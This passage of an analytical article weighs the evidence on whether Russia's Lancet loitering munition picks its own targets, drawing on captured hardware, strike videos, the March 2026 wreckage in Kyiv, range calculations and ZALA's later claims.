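In 2022 he doubted that Russia used AI in drones at all, but by 2025 he thought it did so to a limited extent. His view on whether a machine makes the decision to strike has changed much less. He does not say in any of these statements that a Lancet has selected its own target.

### The computer in the wreckage

In March 2023 Ukrainians showed the inside of a captured Lancet. It held a Jetson TX2, a small computer that the American company Nvidia sells for running AI software on robots and drones. This is among the strongest physical evidence in the debate over the Lancet's autonomy, because a Jetson can run a neural network that detects vehicles in live video without a radio link to a larger computer. The Lancet already had a capable computer on board despite its small size, which Breaking Defense argues leaves little room for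 a big one.

The find also came seven months before the Toretsk video. If ordinary Lancets carried this computer by early 2023, ZALA could have added the box, and later the names, with a software update, much as Defense Express supposed.

The same computer can run a simple image tracker, a program that suggests targets to an operator, or one that selects targets and attacks them. The Institute for Science and International Security is inconsistent about which of these the Lancet's Jetson does. In its main findings, it states that the Jetson enables the Lancet to "autonomously seek and track specific objects alone or in groups". Its source for the ability to attack in groups is a Forbes article about ZALA's new "swarming" Lancet. The article was published on 18 July 2023, two days after the Rossiya-1 programme, so the claim probably comes from ZALA and not from the wreckage. Later, the Institute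 describes a more modest use, in which the module helps to identify possible targets and passes the information to an operator on the ground.

Investigators would need a particular Lancet's software, and preferably a record of the commands it received in flight, to find out which program it was running. Zakharov said in the July programme that a captured Lancet posed no danger to Russia because ZALA had restricted access to the software. If that protection works, Ukraine could dismantle many Lancets without learning how they choose what to follow.

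The Institute for the Study of War describes another Russian drone, which flew in groups of up to six in May 2025 and reportedly carried a computer from the same Jetson family. According to the Ukrainian reports it cites, that drone detects, classifies and selects targets, and no operator has to authorise the strike. This makes automatic target selection on a small Russian drone more credible than it was in 2023, but it is only weak evidence about the Lancet, which has an operator and a video link. According to Euromaidan Press' *GUR*, Ukrainian military intelligence still described the Lancet in March 2026 as needing pilots to steer it in real time.

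### Testing three explanations

Three kinds of software could have produced these videos: an image tracker, recognition software that advises the operator, or software that selects the target itself. The table compares each with what viewers saw.

| Observation | Image tracker | Recognition that advises | Automatic selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator first holds the target in a frame | Expected | Fits | Hard to explain |
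| Box and "target acquired" | Expected | Fits | Fits |
| Lock slides from a vehicle to debris | A common fault | Fits only if recognition is weak or separate from tracking | Possible, but a serious failure |
| Display names the vehicle | Not explained | Expected | Fits |

The frame is the best clue to who chose the RM-70. Holding the launcher in a frame would mark the target for a tracker. Recognition software might also use the frame to check only the area that interests the operator. A drone that chose its own targets would not need this step. The video does not show anyone's hands on the controls, so it is just possible that software was already steering and that Defence Blog mistook this for an operator's work.

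The drifting lock suggests that the Lancet was using a tracker, since trackers are prone to slip onto nearby objects. Software that kept checking during the dive whether the locked object was a vehicle should have detected that the lock had moved to a heap of debris. In January, the Lancet either had no such software or had some that worked badly or didn't affect the steering.

Tracking alone cannot account for the names, which viewers reported only after that failure. The simplest explanation that fits all the evidence is that Lancets had a tracker in October 2023 and ZALA had added recognition by March 2024. The operator would still have chosen the target, with the label as an aid. A label may influence that choice, especially if it appears seconds before impact on a blurred picture, but the Lancet would remain semi-autonomous under the American directive.

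Automatic selection could explain the box and the names, but both could also appear without it. Zakharov's own description suggests that more convincing evidence would be a video in which several vehicles are in view, the operator has not framed any of them, and the drone bypasses a tank to reach a radar. The RM-70 clip shows one launcher, which the operator had already framed.

All of this depends on footage that Russians edited and released. Anyone with editing software can add a box or a vehicle's name, and a clip that starts ten seconds before impact leaves out the minutes in which a crew searched for the target and discussed it. Such edits would mostly make the Lancet look more autonomous than it is, which suits ZALA's advertising. The operator's frame and the dive into the debris don't make it look more autonomous, so they are less likely to have been faked than the box or the names.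 The videos also wouldn't show a mode that Russia wanted to keep secret.

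## The Lancet wreckage in Kyiv, March 2026

In June 2025, nine months before a Lancet came down in central Kyiv, the Institute for the Study of War reviewed both armies' progress with AI drones and found that neither was using them at scale. It wrote that Russia's first drone with machine vision was the Lancet-3, in mid to late 2023. The Institute uses "machine vision" to mean software that works much like an image tracker. Drones with this software "cannot independently distinguish targets", so a person still has to pick one.

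This was more cautious than its October 2023 assessment, which repeated reports that Izdeliye-53 could identify targets automatically. But the Institute had little new evidence about the Lancet. Its footnotes lead back to Defence Blog, Hambling's Forbes article and other sources from the argument over the "target acquired" videos. It adds that the footage showed Lancets hitting artillery and rocket launchers, but never attacking camouflaged targets. That is weak evidence about the software, because a person using the same camera would also struggle to spot camouflaged targets.

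By then the V2U, the newer Russian drone that flies in groups, was more plausibly autonomous than the Lancet. Khomenko, in *New Russian Attack Drone Hunts Targets Without GPS or Human Control*, relays a May 2025 Defense Express analysis. The V2U navigates by comparing the ground below with stored pictures and identifies targets with machine vision, while the Lancet "relies heavily on operator input and satellite navigation".

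Even for the V2U, sources disagree about who picks the target. Defense Express thought the drone could "potentially" select a target without a person, and the reports that the Institute for the Study of War relied on stated this more firmly. SMG Conferences cites a more cautious entry in the database of Ukraine's military intelligence agency, HUR: "automatic targeting possible". Euromaidan Press calls the V2U semi-autonomous.

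According to the Institute, the V2Us in one group had wings painted in different colours so that they could recognise one another. One of its sources was the Telegram channel of Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio-warfare specialist known as "Flash". By March 2026 Beskrestnov was advising Ukraine's defence minister, and an argument about the Lancet centred on painted markings.

### Debris near the Independence Monument

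The drones reached Kyiv at about 8:26 a.m. on Monday, 16 March 2026. According to Kyiv Post, debris from one of them fell near the Independence Monument on the Maidan, the city's central square. The mayor reported no fire or casualties. It was unclear whether the square was the target.

By early afternoon Defense Express, citing its own sources, had identified the drone as a new type of Lancet. It pointed to the X-shaped tail, the rear propeller and a marking on the wing. It also said the drone had very probably used AI to fly in a swarm, navigate and find targets without a direct link to an operator. Interfax-Ukraine's *Lancet downed in central Kyiv likely equipped with AI* (2026) reported the claim at 13:01.

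Defense Express was right about the model, but its evidence for AI was thin. The New Voice of Ukraine quotes its reasoning: "This is indicated by very unusual markings in the form of colored circles." V2Us carry similar circles, possibly to help them keep formation. Defense Express had therefore inferred the Lancet's AI from its similar markings to a drone whose own autonomy was uncertain. The circles are reasonable evidence that Russia meant these Lancets to fly as a group, but a drone can follow another drone without being able to recognise a tank or decide to attack it.

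Defense Express also did not rule out that the drones had used mobile networks or mesh modems, which pass radio signals from one drone to the next. Either could have carried video to an operator, which makes it harder to argue that the drones had none. Four days later Markic (2026), in *Ukraine, the case of the LANCET loitering munition over Kyiv*, wrote that the use of mesh modems "appears to be confirmed", but did not say who had confirmed it.

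Beskrestnov rejected the story within the hour. In Interfax-Ukraine's *No Lancets can reach Kyiv* (2026), published at 13:43, he said that Lancets had neither the battery capacity nor the radio range to reach the city. He thought Russia had probably dropped the debris from Shaheds, its long-range attack drones of Iranian design, as an information operation. Andriy Kovalenko, who heads a Ukrainian government centre against disinformation, also thought this possible. The air force did not list Lancets among the 211 drones it counted that night, though it did include unnamed "other types". Beskrestnov warned that it was too early for a definitive judgement because his side was still studying radio signals, radar data and video.

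### Forty drones without warheads

Beskrestnov soon revised his view. The Conflict Intelligence Team reports him as saying that a Lancet with a battery in place of its warhead could potentially reach Kyiv from Belarus. Militarnyi's *Russia Attacks Kyiv With Unidentified Drone With X-Shaped Wings* (2026) had already suggested something similar on 16 March, that the Russians had given up some of the payload to make room for batteries. Beskrestnov also asked people between Kyiv and Chernihiv, a city to the north-east, to report any debris they found.

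On 17 March he published a full account, available in English in ArmyInform's *Russian-style showmanship* (2026). He wrote that Russia had removed the warheads from 40 Lancets and fitted extra batteries, and that the crews had waited for a wind blowing towards Kyiv and launched from the closest point they could find. Shaheds carrying pieces of Lancet flew with them, in case none of the real ones got through. By his account, air defences stopped most of the group, and a few Lancets reached the city. The flight took place on 16 March, the date given in Ukrinform's *Ukrainian Defense Ministry advisor explains why Russia launched 40 Lancet drones*. ArmyInform's text mistakenly dates it to the morning of 17 March, although its own headline says "yesterday".

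Beskrestnov thought the purpose was to impress Russian viewers and perhaps to help ZALA win new orders. He was guessing about the purpose, and he did not explain how he arrived at the figure of 40.

Other officials supported the claim that a Lancet had flown to Kyiv. On 18 March Vladyslav Vlasiuk, the president's adviser on sanctions, said that one had crashed near the square after arriving under its own power, with modifications that extended its range (Khomenko, *Russian Lancet Drones Reaching Kyiv Equipped With Western Technology, Ukraine Says*). On 23 March HUR identified the remains of a drone shot down over Kyiv on 16 March as a Lancet. Neither statement confirms that there were 40 drones or that they carried no warheads, so both details depend on Beskrestnov.

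### Why the distance matters

Much of the case for an autonomous Lancet was based on distance. Reports gave several different figures, and some confused how far the drone can fly with how far away its operator can control it.

| Distance | What it measures |
|---|---|
| About 50 km | The usual radius of stable radio contact with the operator |
| 90 km, with a record of 136 km | Flights that Russia has claimed |
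| About 90 km | Kyiv to Belarus |
| Over 200 km | Kyiv to the nearest Russian territory |

A Lancet-3 that cruises at 110 km/h for 40 minutes covers about 73 kilometres. At that speed, a 200-kilometre flight takes 109 minutes. A tailwind of 40 km/h would cut this to 80 minutes, still twice the normal endurance, so Beskrestnov's account is plausible only if the drone had the extra batteries as well as the wind. A flight from Belarus would take about 49 minutes in still air, so the drone would need much less extra battery capacity or tailwind. Nobody has publicly established where it was launched.

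Radio control has a separate limit, because the Earth's curvature eventually blocks the signal. For an antenna near the ground, the usual approximation is:

radio horizon in km ≈ 4.12 × √(drone's height in metres)

A drone stays above the radio horizon out to about 160 kilometres when it flies at 1,500 metres, but only out to about 41 kilometres at 100 metres. This fits Beskrestnov's remark that a crew could control the Lancets by radio at an altitude of 1.5 kilometres, but not all the way down to the ground in an attack. A relay drone nearer the target would make it much easier to keep radio contact at low altitude.

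So a Lancet over central Kyiv had probably either flown part of the route automatically or used a relay. A drone can follow a route automatically by using satellite navigation or matching the terrain below. The KUB has long flown to preset coordinates without choosing what to hit. A relay keeps an operator involved. Markic also suggests that a Shahed may have carried the Lancet most of the way and released it. The Lancet could have reached Kyiv by any of these means without selecting a target.

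Later advertising further weakens the argument from distance. In October 2026 ZALA's representative Vadim Shevchuk claimed a radio range of more than 250 kilometres, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Искусственный интеллект учится на передовой* (2026). If that is true, an operator inside Russia might be able to control a drone over Kyiv. But the figure is a sales claim, and it is weak evidence about the equipment on drones that flew seven months earlier.

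The claim of an autonomous strike is even weaker if Beskrestnov is right that these Lancets carried no warheads. Russia could still have used the flight to test recognition software, but a piece of wing on the Maidan cannot show whether the software found anything.

### The picture in the drone's memory

Oleksii Hetman, a military analyst and retired major, explained on the television channel Kyiv 24 how such a drone might find its target. According to TSN's *How AI-guided Lancet drone reached central Kyiv*, he said that it stores a photograph or short video of the target. Its camera scans the ground during the flight, and when part of the view matches the stored picture, the drone corrects its course towards it. He compared this to photographing a flower and asking Google what it is. He added that jamming the operator's signal would not stop the drone, because it needs no outside commands.

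Hetman's description of how image matching works is sensible, but his interview adds no evidence for Defense Express's claim. He cites no examination of the wreckage, no recovered software and no source inside Ukrainian intelligence. He was explaining drones that people describe as having artificial intelligence, when the press was reporting that this Lancet was one of them.

Image matching also would not establish who chose the target. As with the image loaded into the KUB, that depends on whether the software looks for one particular object or for anything of the same type. Hetman's "photo in its memory" suggests a particular object, while naming an unknown flower is closer to recognising a type.

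### What HUR wrote about the guidance

HUR gave the most authoritative description when it identified the wreckage on 23 March. It covered the Lancet together with the Scalpel, a smaller munition from another manufacturer. According to HUR, as translated by Hubina (2026) in *Ukrainian intelligence agency reveals inner components of Russian Lancet and Scalpel drones*, "both UAVs are guided by an operator in real time". In the Lancet, however, "the enemy is attempting to introduce autonomous guidance elements", including AI modules and in particular systems based on Nvidia's Jetson computer.

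ArmyInform's *Ukraine’s Military Intelligence Releases Detailed Information on Russian Loitering Munitions* (2026) has "elements of autonomous targeting" instead. An English reader could take "targeting" to mean choosing what to hit, whereas "guidance" may mean only steering towards it. The Ukrainian word was presumably *navedennia*, which can cover both aiming and guiding, so neither translation is strong evidence of which one HUR meant. In both versions, an operator guides the Lancet and Russia is still trying to add autonomy. HUR does not say which tasks the new elements perform or how well they work.

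HUR described the Lancet in general and did not explain how the drones that flew to Kyiv, which had unusual modifications, were controlled. Still, HUR had access to the wreckage and little reason to play down the Lancet's autonomy. It published the description to increase pressure for sanctions, and a drone that used American chips to find and attack people on its own would have served that purpose better than one flown by a pilot.

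Vlasiuk said the recovered drones contained cameras, additional memory, a processor and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. These parts would suit navigation by terrain matching, which Euromaidan Press thought Russia was testing on the Lancet, but they could also support target recognition. Investigators would have to read the software to know how the drones used them, as with the Jetson that Ukrainians found in 2023. Beskrestnov welcomed the chance to study the downed drones' electronics, but neither he nor Vlasiuk nor HUR described the drones' software in March.

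### ZALA's claims since Kyiv

In June ZALA gave its clearest account yet of how the operator and software divide the work, telling the news agency TASS that the Lancet's IRRA system marks potential targets. It said that once the operator confirms one, the drone locks onto it, follows it by itself, and can finish the attack if the radio link breaks. Lenta.ru's *Раскрыта способность «Ланцета» довести атаку до конца даже без участия человека* (2026) quotes this in full beneath a headline about completing an attack "even without human participation". Balakirev's *Zala*, a report for the state broadcaster's news site Vesti, leaves out the operator's confirmation, so readers could easily conclude that the Lancet attacks targets without human approval.

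IRRA seems to give software a larger role than before. In August 2025 ZALA said that an operator pointed to an object and the Lancet then held it. Now the software makes suggestions first. The operator's approval still keeps the drone out of the American category of autonomous weapons, provided that crews cannot switch off the confirmation step. How effective the approval is as a check depends on how long the operator has to look. ZALA advertises shorter reaction times and less work for the crew, which could also mean less scrutiny of each suggestion.

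A Russian soldier's account from August describes a less autonomous Lancet. In *В ВС РФ рассказали о связке дронов ZALA и "Ланцет"* (Mironov, 2026), the soldier, a senior drone operator, says that a ZALA reconnaissance drone waits over the target and relays the Lancet's signal. He says his crew guided a Lancet "literally to the ground" this way. He was speaking to state media and gave no date or place, but he had no obvious motive to make the Lancet sound less advanced than it is.

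Then in November ZALA announced Arsenal, an onboard computer and software package compatible with all its drones. According to Lenta.ru's *Дроны ZALA ударят по цели без спутниковой навигации* (2026), it can search for, classify and track objects autonomously, using ordinary and thermal cameras, and can navigate by day or night without satellites. It processes images on board, so the drone need not keep sending them to the ground. An autonomous attack would require the same abilities. But Arsenal also displays the speed, size and distance of moving objects on a screen, which would be useful only if somebody was watching. ZALA did not claim that Arsenal chooses which object to attack, and compatibility with the Lancet does not mean that any Lancet at the front carries it.
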